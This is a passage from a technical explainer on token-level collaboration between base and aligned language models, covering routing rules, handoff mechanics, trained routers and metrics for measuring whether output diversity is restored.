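Fei and colleagues found that when a single token was inserted, the base model could turn it into a different word. On school mathematics problems, the aligned Llama-2 model mostly began with "Sure". The base model then added "ly", and answers that began with "Surely" were usually worse. Nudging therefore inserts the aligned model's text up to the first space, which here is "Sure," with its comma.

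Splitting a word can also give the receiving model an unfamiliar sequence of tokens. A tokenizer divides a given text into tokens in one standard way, and the model is trained only on that version. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) explains that when a program forces a token boundary somewhere else, no later token can cross it, so the joined tokens may differ from the standard division of the same text.

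Suppose a model's tokenizer has a single token for "Hawaii". The model's training data then hardly ever contains "Haw" followed by "aii" as separate tokens. If another model stops after "Haw" and the first model takes over, it may give "aii" a very low probability and write "Hawthorne" instead. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Are you going to finish that?*, studied prompts that end partway through an expected token, and found that the damage to the next prediction doesn't shrink with model size and often grows.

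A base model and its aligned version usually share a tokenizer, but Wang and colleagues still report mismatches, particularly around punctuation, special tokens and rare words. BACo therefore has one model write all the tokens of a word or formatting element.

To apply this rule, the program has to detect when a word has ended, but BACo's pseudocode doesn't include a way to do this. Many tokenizers attach the space to the front of the next word, so the token "Canyon" is the same whether or not "lands" follows. One solution is to predict one more token with the current model and treat the word as finished only if that token begins with a space or punctuation.

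In Nudging's published algorithm, the aligned model always supplies a whole word, but the switch away from the base model can come after any token, even in the middle of a word. Mid-word switches are probably rare, because the later pieces of a word are usually easy to predict.

Rules based on spaces work less well outside English, the only language Fei and colleagues tested. Chinese text has no spaces between words, so taking the aligned model's text up to the first space could insert a whole phrase. Xu and colleagues found that up to 25% of Chinese word boundaries don't line up with token boundaries. The same problem affects code and languages with many compound words. In these cases, waiting for the end of a word doesn't guarantee a clean switch.

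*Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* offers a more general solution, a method for converting a token-based model into one that generates bytes, the small units in which computers store text. The conversion leaves the model's output distribution almost unchanged. A program could switch between two converted models at any point without forcing a token boundary. But a switch could still turn "Sure" into "Surely", so the program would also need a word rule.

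### Passing text between the models

If the two models share a tokenizer, the program can add each new token directly to both inputs. Otherwise, it converts the new word's tokens to text, and each model's tokenizer splits that text into tokens again.

After a switch, the model taking over must process the words the other model wrote before it can predict the next one. Language models keep their earlier computations in a cache, so the model only needs to process the new tokens, and it can process several in a single pass. Fei and colleagues update both models' caches after every round. If the models use different tokenizers, a new word may occasionally change how the end of the earlier text is divided into tokens, and the program must then also discard the cached results for the tokens that changed.

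With cached prefixes, Nudging ran at 87% of the base model's speed. The BACo prototype produced 19.2 tokens a second, compared with 40.0 for the aligned model alone, and its peak memory use was 29.2 GiB instead of 15.1. Nudging's small aligned model adds little work, whereas BACo ran two 8B models and may need both at every token. BACo was still faster than some other ways of getting varied answers, such as asking the aligned model for ten answers in turn within one conversation, which produced 4.1 tokens a second. Wang and colleagues suggest storing the aligned model as a small set of changes to the base model, which would save much of the extra memory.

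### Ending the answer

An answer ends when a model produces a special end token and the program accepts it. Base models don't reliably end their answers. When asked what a trip costs, Llama-2-70B answered, then wrote and answered several variations of the question. Both methods therefore use the aligned model, in different ways, to determine when to stop.

In Nudging, the check happens only when the base model's top-1 probability falls below γ. The aligned model then writes up to 16 tokens. If it reaches the end token, the program adds the whole passage to the answer and stops; otherwise, the program keeps only the first word. This lets the aligned model write a short closing sentence without interruption.

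In BACo, either model can draw the end token, but the program accepts it only if the aligned model ranks it first at that position. Otherwise the program redraws from the same model with the end token excluded, an exception to the principle that every token comes from one model's unaltered distribution.

BACo's rule can prevent an answer from ending but can't force it to end. Suppose the answer is complete and the aligned model ranks the end token first, but the base model's top-1 probability is 0.25 because a web page could continue in many ways. With γ at 0.4, BACo-P uses the base model, which may start a new "Instruction:". With the same uncertainty, Nudging switches to the aligned model, which ends the answer. If the base model instead gives "Question:" a probability of 0.9, Nudging continues with the base model, while BACo-P uses the aligned model and will probably stop.

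The two models may also use different end tokens. In Llama 3, the base model uses a token that marks the end of a document, while the aligned model uses one that marks the end of a turn. The program has to treat the two tokens as equivalent, or the aligned model may never rank the base model's end token first.

### A ten-word example

The table follows BACo-P, with γ set to 0.4, through the invented answer "You could spend a week in Utah, hiking through Canyonlands." The example assumes that the tokenizer splits "Canyonlands" in two and that the program treats punctuation marks as separate units.

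| Next token | Base model's top-1 probability | Writer | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| You | 0.30 | Aligned | The aligned model always writes the first word |
| could spend a week in | 0.44 to 0.71 | Aligned | Above 0.4 at every word |
| Utah | 0.30 | Base | Below 0.4 |
| comma | 0.35 | Base | Below 0.4 |
| hiking | 0.12 | Base | Below 0.4 |
| through | 0.55 | Aligned | Above 0.4 |
| Canyon | 0.21 | Base | Below 0.4 |
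| lands | 0.90 | Base | Above 0.4, but the word is unfinished, so the program blocks the switch |
| full stop | 0.57 | Aligned | Above 0.4 |
| end token | 0.48 | Aligned | Above 0.4, and the aligned model ranks the end token first |

The blocked switch is typical. The base model is uncertain which park to name, but once it has written "Canyon", the rest of the name is easy to predict, so its top-1 probability jumps in the middle of the word. Without the word rule, BACo-P would often take the first piece of an unusual name from the base model and the rest from the aligned model. Here, the aligned model might add "s", and the text would no longer name the park.

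The end-token rule has no effect in this trace. It would matter if the aligned model ranked "Bring" first after the full stop but drew the end token. The program would then draw again, and the answer would continue.

### Answers that stop too early

Even with these rules, an answer can stop before it says anything useful. In a set of ten BACo answers to a request for a joke, one reads only "Here's one for ya." Wang and colleagues explain that the router switched models after "ya." and the new model couldn't continue coherently, so it probably gave the end token a high probability.

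They don't identify the two models, but the informal "ya" suggests that the base model wrote it and the aligned model then ended the answer. They also warn that an aligned model may stop early when the base model has added unlikely words, because the text has become unfamiliar. An end token soon after a switch to the aligned model is therefore a useful sign of this problem, and a program can detect it by recording which model wrote each token.

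BACo's end-token rule can't prevent this kind of failure. It blocks end tokens that only the base model favours, as well as unlikely ones that the aligned model draws by chance. But if the aligned model wrongly ranks the end token first, the program accepts it.

The same thing probably happened in the story about the girl and her dog, which stopped two sentences short when γ was 0.9. If the end-token rule was active, the aligned model must have ranked the end token first at that point. Wang and colleagues found that early stopping becomes more common as users adjust the router towards diversity. They see some benefit in this, because it can end an answer before the text becomes repetitive or goes off topic.

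The paper's remedy is to detect unusually short outputs and generate them again. This takes little extra compute because the discarded text is short. However, the minimum length must depend on the request, since "Name one reputed job" needs only a few words. Restarting also requires sampling, because greedy decoding would produce the same short answer again. Discarding short outputs may also reduce diversity if unusual openings are the most likely to make the aligned model stop.

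Another option is to tell the aligned model in its prompt to continue the existing text, as Cheng and colleagues did with their large model. Their prompt also lets the large model correct a bad opening, which it needed to do for fewer than one query in ten. Allowing corrections would be riskier in BACo, where the aligned model might "correct" Utah to Maine.

### Answers that don't stop

The base model can cause the opposite failure, an answer that repeats itself or lists items until it reaches the length limit. When asked to name one reputed job without an aligned model involved, Llama-3-8B told a story about an actor, then wrote "Instruction: Name one reputed company" and answered that too. It kept writing new instructions and eventually began repeating itself. Recurring labels or phrases are therefore a warning sign, as is an answer that uses every available token.

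Nudging is vulnerable to loops because repeated text is easy to predict. Once the base model starts repeating itself, its top-1 probability tends to stay above γ, so the aligned model is not called. Fei and colleagues added two checks to stop these loops. If the base model writes more than 16 tokens between two inserted words and the same passage already appears in the answer, the program discards the new copy and calls the aligned model. If the aligned model supplies the same word three times in a row, generation stops. Generation is also limited to 512 tokens.

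BACo-P is better protected against exact loops because it switches to the aligned model when the base model is highly confident. A list that keeps changing is harder to stop, because each new item can make the base model uncertain again, so it keeps generating. The end-token rule doesn't help if the base model never samples an end token. Lowering γ once an answer passes a certain length would bring the aligned model back, but the aligned model would then also choose any later items that the user did want.

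## Training a router to choose the model

Hand-written routers decide from one or two numbers, so they can't distinguish the free choice of a summer destination from the advertisement problem. A trained router can use much more information, often including a model's hidden state, the internal vector from which the model computes its next-token scores. This vector reflects the whole text so far, so in principle a router could learn from it that "You could spend a week in" leads to a free choice and that the start of an answer does not.

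What a router learns depends on its training objective. Researchers have mostly trained routers to make a small model more accurate or a large one cheaper to use, and none of the routers below was trained to increase diversity.

### Co-LLM and the hidden choice of writer

Shen, Lang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Decode Collaboratively with Multiple Language Models*, introduced Co-LLM, in which a small model learns when to let a larger or more specialised model write the next token. They call the small model the base model, but they fine-tune it for each task, so it isn't a base model in the sense used for Nudging and BACo. The other model, the assistant, stays frozen, and in most of their experiments has had no instruction training.

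The training data consist of questions with reference answers, and nothing in them indicates which model should write which token. Shen and colleagues therefore treat the writer of each token as a hidden variable Z, which is 0 for the small model and 1 for the assistant. If d is the router's probability of deferring to the assistant, the probability of the next token y is a sum over both possibilities:

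P(y | c) = (1 − d) · P_small(y | c) + d · P_assistant(y | c)

Each token's probability is a sum over the two models, and training raises the product of these probabilities over all the tokens of the reference answers. Because the sum covers both models, nobody has to label which one produced each token (Z). The choice of model depends only on the text so far, not on which model produced it, so the calculation needs two terms per token and doesn't have to go through all the possible sequences of models.

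The router is very small. It computes d = σ(θ · h), where h is the small model's last hidden state, θ contains one learned weight for each entry of h, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts θ and the small model together. It needs only the probability of the reference token from the assistant.

Suppose the next word of a reference answer is the name of a drug, and d is currently 0.20. The small model gives the name a probability of 0.10 and the assistant gives it 0.60. The combined probability is 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.20. The assistant supplies 0.12 of this, a share of r = 0.12 / 0.20 = 0.60. The slope of the log-likelihood with respect to θ · h is r − d, which is 0.40 here, so training raises d. The table compares this case with two others.

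| P_small | P_assistant | Combined | Assistant's share, r | Push on the router, r − d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.60 | +0.40 |
| 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.04 | −0.16 |
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0 |

Training shifts the router towards whichever model gave the reference token the higher probability, and leaves it unchanged if they tie. The small model trains on the same token, but with a weight of 1 − r. In the first row, its gradient is 40% of what it would be in ordinary fine-tuning, so it learns less from tokens the assistant predicts better.

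Shen and colleagues found that θ needs a good initialization. They first train it on rough labels, which are 1 where the assistant's top token matches the reference and the small model's does not, and 0 everywhere else. They then train θ to maximize the likelihood, so its choices can depart from the labels. A version that kept the labels fixed did worse on all four benchmarks.

During generation, the assistant generates a token whenever d exceeds a threshold, η, and both models decode greedily. The researchers chose η for each task on a small validation set. The values ranged from 0.05 to 0.80, so a threshold that works for one task or pair of models may be much too high or too low for another.

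### How well Co-LLM works

The main comparison pairs Llama-2-7B with an untuned Llama-2-70B. AlpacaEval measures how often a GPT-4 judge prefers a model's answer over one from an older OpenAI model. MATH contains competition math problems, and BioASQ contains biomedical questions.

| System | AlpacaEval | GSM8K | MATH | BioASQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70B, untuned | 11.6 | 13.5 | 2.1 | 30.8 |
| 7B, fine-tuned | 69.3 | 34.5 | 7.6 | 33.0 |
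| Random switching | 46.3 | 17.0 | 6.1 | 14.3 |
| Co-LLM | 71.9 | 45.0 | 15.1 | 36.5 |
| Proxy tuning | 72.3 | 52.5 | 17.3 | 38.1 |
| 70B, fine-tuned | 78.6 | 52.5 | 11.7 | 35.5 |
| Share of Co-LLM's tokens from the 70B model | 10% | 10% | 60% | 20% |

Co-LLM scored higher than either of its models alone, while random switching scored well below the fine-tuned 7B model. The choice of which tokens to hand over therefore matters a great deal. The 10.5-point gain on GSM8K is fairly convincing even with only 200 test problems, but the 2.6-point gain on AlpacaEval could be noise. The paper describes the calls to the 70B model as occasional, which is true of AlpacaEval and GSM8K but not of MATH.

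Proxy tuning did better than Co-LLM on all four benchmarks, though it has to run the large model at every token. Its advantage depends on the models having similar pretraining. When the large model was Llemma-34B, a mathematical model, and the small ones were general Llama models, proxy tuning scored 30.0 on GSM8K and Co-LLM scored 43.5.

On AlpacaEval, the small model was instruction-tuned and the large one was not, so the router switched from an aligned model to a base model for some tokens, as BACo does. In one example, the aligned 7B model writes the layout of a list and the 70B base model fills in the items. BACo aims for a similar division, but Co-LLM learned it because the 70B model was better at predicting the facts in the reference answers. Variety was not a factor in the training.

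The pair can also fail in the same way as BACo. In an answer about kubdari, a Georgian dish, the ingredient list included a cup of chopped parsley, a cup of chopped cilantro, a cup of chopped dill, and so on in the same pattern. Shen and colleagues explain that a single bad token from an untuned assistant can start such a cascade, and they suggest a router that can backtrack.

### Rewards for quality and cost

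Co-LLM's objective evaluates one token at a time, in the context of a correct reference answer, but a token that differs from the reference may still lead to a good answer. *CITER* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) accounts for this by treating generation as a series of decisions. The router picks the small or the large model at each step, and its reward depends on the accuracy of the final answer and the compute used to produce it.

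Completing the answer to test every decision would be expensive, so they label most tokens by a shortcut:

1. If the small model's token matches the reference, the label is "small".
2. If only the large model's token matches, the label is "large".
3. If neither matches, the program accepts the small model's token and completes the answer with the current router. The label is "small" if the final answer is correct and "large" if it isn't.

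The first two cases determine the labels for about 80 to 90% of tokens. The router then learns to predict the labels, and the researchers repeat the process with the improved router. Under their simplifying assumptions, the separate term for compute drops out of the training loss. Compute still affects routing through the labels, which favour the small model whenever it is good enough, and through a threshold that users can adjust.

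Zheng and colleagues tested CITER with Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2-72B on five benchmarks. CITER used up to 27% less compute than Co-LLM at similar accuracy, or reached up to 17% better accuracy with the same compute. The paper's introduction gives 30% and 25% instead. Both pairs of figures come from the best points on a curve, so a typical gain would be smaller.

### Labels for tokens that change the path

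*R2R* (Fu, Ge and colleagues, 2025) uses the large model's reasoning as the standard for judging the small model's tokens. It pairs two DeepSeek reasoning models, R1-1.5B and R1-32B. The large model writes a full response, and the small one then predicts each token of it. Wherever their top tokens differ, the large model continues from the small model's token to the end of the sentence. A third model, Qwen2.5-72B, compares that sentence with the original and labels the difference as neutral, like "let's" for "let us", or divergent, meaning it changes the reasoning.

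Across 7.6 million tokens, the two models differed at 10.8% of positions, and 4.9% of all positions were divergent, so more than half of the disagreements were harmless. The share of divergent positions was 2.8% for mathematics, 4.7% for code and 9.7% for general questions.

The router, a network with 56 million parameters, takes the small model's hidden state, its chosen token and its 100 highest scores, and predicts whether the token is divergent. When it predicts divergence, the large model replaces the token. The small model's entropy averaged 1.70 at divergent tokens and 0.45 elsewhere, so uncertainty is a useful but imperfect sign of divergence.

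When the large model handled 12.9% of the tokens, accuracy was 4.6 times that of the small model alone. R2R was 2.8 times as fast as the large model at similar accuracy. To check the labels themselves, Fu and colleagues applied them directly to 17 competition problems that the large model had solved, and the combination solved 16. The paper reports that the small model wrote only 3% of the tokens in this test, but this is presumably an error for the large model, because the two models agree on about nine tokens in ten.

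### How well the small model can continue

After a handoff, the small model has to continue from a token it might not have chosen. The large model may skip a step that the small one needs to write out. *Select to Think* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) partly avoids this problem by letting the large model choose only among the small model's candidates. The large model's preferred token was among a 1.5B model's top eight in 95% of cases. But the large model still picks the candidate it finds most likely itself.

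Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FutureBridge*, wanted to choose the token that helps the small model most. Ideally, they would insert each candidate, let the small model finish, and check the answer. That takes one complete generation per candidate, so they use a substitute:

1. The large model continues the text to a final answer, and the program keeps the continuation only if the answer is correct.
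2. The program collects the top eight candidates for the current token from each model.
3. It inserts each candidate in turn, followed by the same continuation from the large model.
4. The score of a candidate is the average log-probability that the small model gives to the first 64 tokens of that continuation.
5. A small add-on to the small model learns to predict these scores from the text so far and the candidate alone.

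The score measures how well a candidate fits one particular correct continuation, so a candidate with a low score can still lead to a correct answer. The researchers compared the scores with complete generations on three benchmarks. The learned scores ranked pairs of candidates correctly 7.1 percentage points more often than the large model's probabilities did.

FutureBridge calls the large model when the small model's entropy is in roughly the top 1%, at most eight times per problem, rather than learning when to call it. With Qwen3-1.7B as the small model and Qwen3-32B as the large one, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 50.4%, with 4.8 calls per problem. Select to Think's method reached 49.1% with the same number of calls, so most of the improvement doesn't depend on FutureBridge's new scores. The scores made more difference for Qwen3-0.6B, where FutureBridge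 reached 43.6% and Select to Think's method 36.5%. This fits the idea that a weaker model has more trouble continuing from the large model's most probable token.

### The limit on choosing between fixed models

All of these methods take each token from one of the available models. Xiong, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Level LLM Collaboration via FusionRoute*, argue that this limits what any router can guarantee. They first consider a favourable case in which, after every possible text, at least one model offers a next token whose value is within Δ of the best available. A router that always picks that model loses at most T · Δ over an answer of T tokens.

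This is a strong assumption, because it covers every text that the models might produce, including bad ones that never appear in the training data. A more realistic assumption is that one of the models offers a good token whenever the text so far could still lead to a good answer. Xiong and colleagues prove that, with only this assumption, no router can be sure of finding a sequence of handoffs that gives a nearly perfect answer from the information they allow it, even if such a sequence exists.

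The proof constructs a worst case with two models and a 20-token answer, where each token is worth up to one point. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to choose the models for the first ten tokens, and each produces a different text. The remaining tokens earn nearly full points after exactly one of these texts and almost nothing after any other.

The router has no information that identifies the good text. For each possible next token, it receives only the score that an ideal writer would reach from there. An ideal writer could recover from any of the 1,024 texts by using tokens that neither model offers, so this score is the same for every route. The router's choice is therefore arbitrary, and in the worst case the router averages about 11 points out of 20.

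*Token-Level LLM Collaboration via FusionRoute* states the conclusion more broadly in its lay summary, as a proof that simple switching cannot always produce the best possible answer. The theorem itself is about the information available to a router, and it applies most directly to routers that learn by imitating good answers, as Co-LLM's does. It leaves out the information CITER gets by sometimes completing an answer with its own two models to see how it turns out. The construction also assumes that each model always writes the same token after the same text, whereas BACo samples, and a base model gives at least a small probability to almost any token.

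FusionRoute's remedy is to let the router adjust the chosen model's distribution. The router is itself a language model, and the system adds the two models' log-probabilities:

log P_final(y | c) = log P_router(y | c) + log P_chosen(y | c), up to normalisation

Training has two stages. The router first learns to predict reference answers and to choose a model at positions where the models' top tokens differ. It then learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, which teaches it to correct the chosen model where that model is weak.

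With three Llama 3 specialists in mathematics, code and instruction following, FusionRoute averaged 0.566 over five benchmarks. The best specialist averaged 0.512, and a single model with the same training as the router averaged 0.536, so combining the models added about 0.03. On GSM8K, the mathematics specialist scored 0.86 and FusionRoute scored 0.82, so the Llama 3 results don't support the paper's claim that FusionRoute matches or exceeds the specialists on their strongest benchmarks.

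The correction could increase or reduce variety, depending on how the router is trained. Adding log-probabilities multiplies the distributions, which tends to favour tokens that both models rank highly. In the summer-trip example, multiplying the aligned model's distribution by the base model's broad one raises the probability of Maine from 0.96 to about 0.98, so the product is narrower than either distribution. To restore variety, the router would have to learn to lower the probability of the token that the chosen model prefers.

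### A soft weight instead of a switch

TARo doesn't choose a writer at all. Rai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TARo*, combine a general model with a second model trained to prefer correct reasoning steps. A small network reads both models' scores and sets a weight α for each token, and the next token comes from the blend:

z = (1 − α) · z_general + α · z_reasoning

Here z is a model's scores before softmax. Unlike BACo's w, α can take any value between 0 and 1. With the base and aligned models from the trip example, an α of 0.5 would give Maine a probability of 0.76, compared with 0.30 from the base model alone and 0.96 from the aligned model alone.

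Blending the two models could help diversity by allowing moderate variety where the router can't clearly classify a position as a free choice. But at the start of an answer, the same blend would leave a 24% chance of an advertisement or other unwanted text. Rai and colleagues also add an optional penalty that pushes α towards 0 or 1, which makes the blend behave more like a switch.

With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the general model, TARo scored 54.4% on 500 MATH problems, compared with 32.0% for the general model alone and 49.2% for a fixed, equal blend. With Qwen-2.5-3B, the mathematics score rose from 60.8% to 64.8%, but the AlpacaEval score fell from 33.6 to 21.6, and the average over three benchmarks was lower than the general model's alone. A learned weight can therefore still give too much influence to a weak partner model.

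TARo trains its router to raise the probability of the reference tokens, as Co-LLM does, even though it blends the models' outputs instead of switching between them.

### Why these objectives don't protect diversity

Each of these methods scores a single answer, or a single token of it, using a reference, a reward or a cost. None of the scores compares one answer with another, so a router can lose all diversity without scoring worse.

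The next table applies the training signals to the summer destination example, assuming that the base model replaces the small or general model, the aligned model replaces the large or specialised one, and the reference answer recommends Maine.

| Method | What training favours | Effect on the choice of state |
|---|---|---|
| Co-LLM | A high probability for the reference token | Pushes towards the aligned model, 0.96 against 0.30 |
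| TARo | The same | Gives more weight to the aligned model |
| CITER | The small model if its top token matches the reference | Labels the position for the base model |
| R2R | The small model if the top tokens match | Labels the position for the base model |
| FutureBridge | Tokens that fit one correct continuation | Favours Maine, because the continuation describes Maine |
| FusionRoute | The right model where the top tokens differ | No signal for routing, because both top tokens are Maine |

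CITER and R2R would leave this choice to the base model, so the suggestions would vary if the program sampled. But they would do this only because the base model is the default, and the same rules would give the choice to the aligned model if that were the default. With the base model as the default, the rules would also give it the first token of the answer, where both models rank "start an answer" first but sampling from the base model can produce an advertisement. Labels based on top tokens can't distinguish that first token from the choice of suggestion, for the same reason that rank counts missed the loss of diversity.

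When the top tokens do differ, R2R's standard reduces variety. Suppose the small model's top token is Utah and the large model's is Maine. The rest of the sentence then changes, the third model marks the difference as divergent, and the router learns to replace Utah with Maine. This kind of replacement often corrects an error in a mathematics problem, but in a travel suggestion it removes a difference in meaning that a user might have wanted.

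A likelihood objective like Co-LLM's can favor variety. If many reference answers recommended states in the same proportions as the base model, the likelihood would be highest when the base model always wrote the state. The problems are the references and the threshold. A prompt in a training set often has only one reference answer, and another aligned model may have written it.

Suppose that references for similar prompts name Maine 70% of the time and the other states in the base model's proportions. An equal mixture of the two models names Maine 63% of the time, so the router would learn to give the aligned model a probability somewhat above 0.5. With the threshold η at 0.5, the aligned model would then write the state in every answer, and the combined system would name other states only 4% of the time, compared with 30% in the references. Choosing the model at random with the learned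 probability would keep the references' proportions, but Co-LLM uses a threshold and also decodes greedily.

Base and aligned models of the same size cost about the same per token, so cost would not help a router choose between the models in BACo's pairs either.

### What a diversity objective would need

Wang and colleagues give three reasons for leaving trained routers out of BACo. First, simple rules already produce substantial gains. Second, no single measure captures every dimension of diversity, and training on several measures at once could create conflicting goals and instability. Third, measuring diversity requires a group of answers for every prompt, which would make training much more complicated and computationally demanding.

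The first reason shows that some improvement is possible without a trained router, but not that training one would add nothing. The second is plausible, since Karouzos and colleagues found that lexical diversity rose while semantic diversity fell. But Wang and colleagues report no attempt to train such a router, so the instability is a prediction. Researchers could also train a router on one measure of semantic diversity and test it on the others. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), which has a chapter on BACo, still describes routing by uncertainty and content.

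A training objective for diversity would have to score k answers to the same prompt together. The simplest version adds the average quality Q to a diversity score D:

J = (1/k) · Σ Q(y_i) + λ · D(y_1, …, y_k)

The weight λ sets how much quality the router can trade for diversity. Training would also require a way to assign each of the k answers credit for the group's diversity. One way is to remove each answer in turn and measure how much D falls.

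Suppose that eight of ten answers suggest Maine, one suggests Utah, and one is an advertisement. If D counts distinct meanings, removing one Maine answer doesn't change D, but removing either the Utah answer or the advertisement lowers it by one. Training would therefore reward the router for producing the advertisement. To prevent this, D has to account for quality, as NoveltyBench's combined measure does.

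Training the router also requires working out which of its decisions mattered. A 100-word answer involves up to 100 decisions, and a single score for the whole answer gives little information about each one. A more direct method would test one position at a time. The program would stop at "You could spend a week in", generate ten continuations in which the base model writes the next word and ten in which the aligned model does, and compare the two groups.

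In the example, the base model's group would name 4.3 different states on average and the aligned model's group 1.4. All would be reasonable suggestions, so the label would be "base". At the start of an answer, the base model's group would also contain about 4.3 kinds of text, but only one kind would be an answer, so the label would be "aligned". A router that reads the hidden state might learn to distinguish these cases.

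This would take a lot of computation. R2R skipped about 90% of positions because the models' top tokens matched, and it needed only one continuation for each of the remaining 815,000. A diversity router can't skip the matching positions, because the summer destination is one of them. Testing all 7.6 million positions with 20 continuations each would take 152 million continuations, nearly 190 times as many as R2R needed. A practical version would have to test a small sample of positions, perhaps mostly those where the base model is uncertain, and rely on the router to generalise to the rest.

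## Measuring whether diversity came back

A test of whether switching has restored diversity has to measure how much several answers to the same prompt differ. It also has to score their quality, because incoherent answers can differ widely. It has to cover several settings of each method, because a single setting shows only one trade-off between diversity and quality. Plotting diversity against quality at each setting gives a curve for each method, and the better method has more diversity at the same quality.

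Wang and colleagues tested BACo this way. They drew ten answers per prompt at a temperature of 1, with nucleus sampling at 0.9. They traced each curve by changing γ for BACo and the temperature for a single model. Pairing each of 11 diversity measures with each of two quality measures gave 22 curves per method.

### Scores for a group of answers

The table scores two invented groups of four answers to a request for a summer trip.

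| | Same state | Different states |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | "Visit Maine in July", "Try Maine this summer", "Consider a Maine holiday", "Head north to Maine" | "Visit Maine in July", "Visit Utah in July", "Visit Alaska in July", "Visit Oregon in July" |
| Distinct-1 | 0.81 | 0.44 |
| Distinct-2 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Self-BLEU (lower is more diverse) | 0 | 0.50 |
| Distinct meanings | 1 | 4 |
| Semantic entropy | 0 | 1.39 |

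*Distinct-n* is the number of different n-word sequences in the group divided by the total number of such sequences. The group with different states has 16 words, but only 7 different ones, so its distinct-1 is 0.44.

*Self-BLEU* measures how much of each answer's wording recurs in the others. In "Visit Utah in July", three of the four words and one of the three word pairs also occur in another answer, so its score is the geometric mean of 3/4 and 1/3, which is 0.5. The full measure usually counts sequences of up to four words, but these answers are too short for that.

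These lexical measures rank the Maine answers as more diverse, although all four make the same suggestion. The semantic measures reverse the ranking. The count of distinct meanings comes from the NoveltyBench classifier, which groups answers that a user would find interchangeable. *Embedding distance* averages this quantity over all pairs of answers, where e is the vector that represents an answer's meaning:

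d(i, j) = 1 − cos(e_i, e_j)

The Vendi score turns the same kind of similarity into an effective number of different answers, from 1 to the size of the group.

*Semantic entropy* starts by clustering answers that imply one another. The probability of a cluster C is the combined probability of its answers, and the score is

−Σ p(C) ln p(C)

If the four answers in each group are equally likely, the entropy is ln 4 = 1.39 when they form four clusters and 0 when they form one. The maximum for ten answers is ln 10 = 2.30.

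Semantic entropy is less useful for long texts, because two long stories rarely imply each other even when they share a plot, so nearly every story forms its own cluster. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, the models continue the plot of a film about Quasi, a hunchbacked torturer in medieval France. The aligned model's stories score 2.06 and BACo's score 2.10, both close to the maximum. Yet of the three randomly chosen stories the paper includes from each, all three from the aligned model end with the king overthrown and Queen Catherine in power. In BACo's three, Quasi becomes pope, becomes a royal chef, or loses his new position after an attack on the palace.

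The score also depends on the number of answers. For the prompt "Name one reputed job", the paper gives BACo a semantic entropy of 2.60, which is higher than ten answers can produce, and the aligned model 0.57. It prints twenty answers from BACo and ten from the aligned model, so the two scores were probably computed from different numbers of answers.

The two quality measures are a reward model's score and perplexity under the aligned model. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. Lower is better, so an answer scores worse when it contains a word to which the aligned model assigns a low probability. Suppose nine of an answer's ten tokens each have a probability of 0.9. The perplexity is 1.10 if the tenth is Maine, at 0.96, but 1.74 if it is Utah, at 0.01, although Utah is just as good a suggestion. Half of the 22 curves use perplexity and therefore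 penalise the kind of variety that BACo is meant to restore.

### Coverage and Dominance

Wang and colleagues reduce the curves to two numbers. For *Coverage*, they first rescale both axes so that different measures are comparable. If x is quality and y is diversity, the rescaled values are

x′ = (x − x_base) / (x_aligned − x_base)

y′ = (y − y_aligned) / (y_max − y_aligned)

The base and aligned values come from running each model alone at a temperature of 1, and y_max is the highest possible diversity score. In the pilot, the base model scored 8.13 meanings and a quality of 1.28, while the aligned model scored 2.58 meanings and a quality of 7.62. With these values, a setting with a quality of 5 and 6 meanings would have x′ = 0.59 for quality and y′ = 0.46 for diversity. Coverage is the area under the curve through a method's points, within a square that runs from 0 to 1 on both axes.

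The calculation discards points outside the square, on the grounds that they have no advantage over the two single models. This is reasonable for a setting with worse quality than the base model, but it would also discard the ideal result, a setting that beat the aligned model on both quality and diversity. The lower limit on quality is lenient because base models often fail to answer the request at all, so very poor text can still count.

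A Coverage score requires results at several settings, so some alternatives to switching don't have one. The most important of these is the response ensemble, which takes five complete answers from the base model and five from the aligned model. Varying the split would trace a curve between the two models without any handoffs, but the researchers tested only the even split.

*Dominance* compares the methods directly by how much of the Pareto frontier each one contributes. The frontier consists of the points, pooled from all methods, that no other point beats on both axes. Each frontier point gets credit for the stretch of frontier nearest to it. A method's Dominance is the harmonic mean of its shares along the two axes.

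Suppose the frontier has three points, written as (quality, diversity). The aligned model supplies (0.9, 0.2), and BACo supplies (0.7, 0.5) and (0.2, 0.8). Diversity spans 0.6 along this frontier. The aligned model gets the part from 0.2 to 0.35, halfway to the next point, which is 0.15 or 25% of the span. Its share of the quality span is 14%, so its Dominance is 18%. BACo's Dominance is 80%.

These shares depend on which other methods are compared, and a method tested at only one setting can't make up much of the frontier. Dominance also gives every part of the frontier equal weight, including the low-quality end.

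### Results by dataset

The main trials used Llama-3-8B and its Instruct version on three datasets. NoveltyBench has short prompts with many valid answers, such as a request to name a capital city in Africa. WildChat has longer, more complicated requests from real users. In Narrative-Discourse, the model gets the title and opening events of a film and has to write the rest of the story.

The averages over all 22 pairs of measures were:

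| Dataset | Coverage: aligned alone | Coverage: Nudging | Coverage: BACo | Dominance: aligned alone | Dominance: Nudging | Dominance: BACo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NoveltyBench | 0.200 | 0.176 | 0.474 | 28.6% | 7.2% | 39.9% |
| WildChat | 0.165 | 0.408 | 0.463 | 44.1% | 13.5% | 38.0% |
| Narrative-Discourse | 0.194 | 0.199 | 0.271 | 44.4% | 8.1% | 20.3% |
| Average | 0.186 | 0.261 | 0.403 | 39.0% | 9.6% | 32.7% |

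The semantic measures alone gave:

| Dataset | Coverage: aligned alone | Coverage: Nudging | Coverage: BACo | Dominance: aligned alone | Dominance: Nudging | Dominance: BACo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NoveltyBench | 0.128 | 0.161 | 0.452 | 17.2% | 7.6% | 48.8% |
| WildChat | 0.077 | 0.387 | 0.454 | 29.1% | 15.6% | 48.5% |
| Narrative-Discourse | 0.106 | 0.194 | 0.174 | 41.2% | 6.5% | 24.2% |
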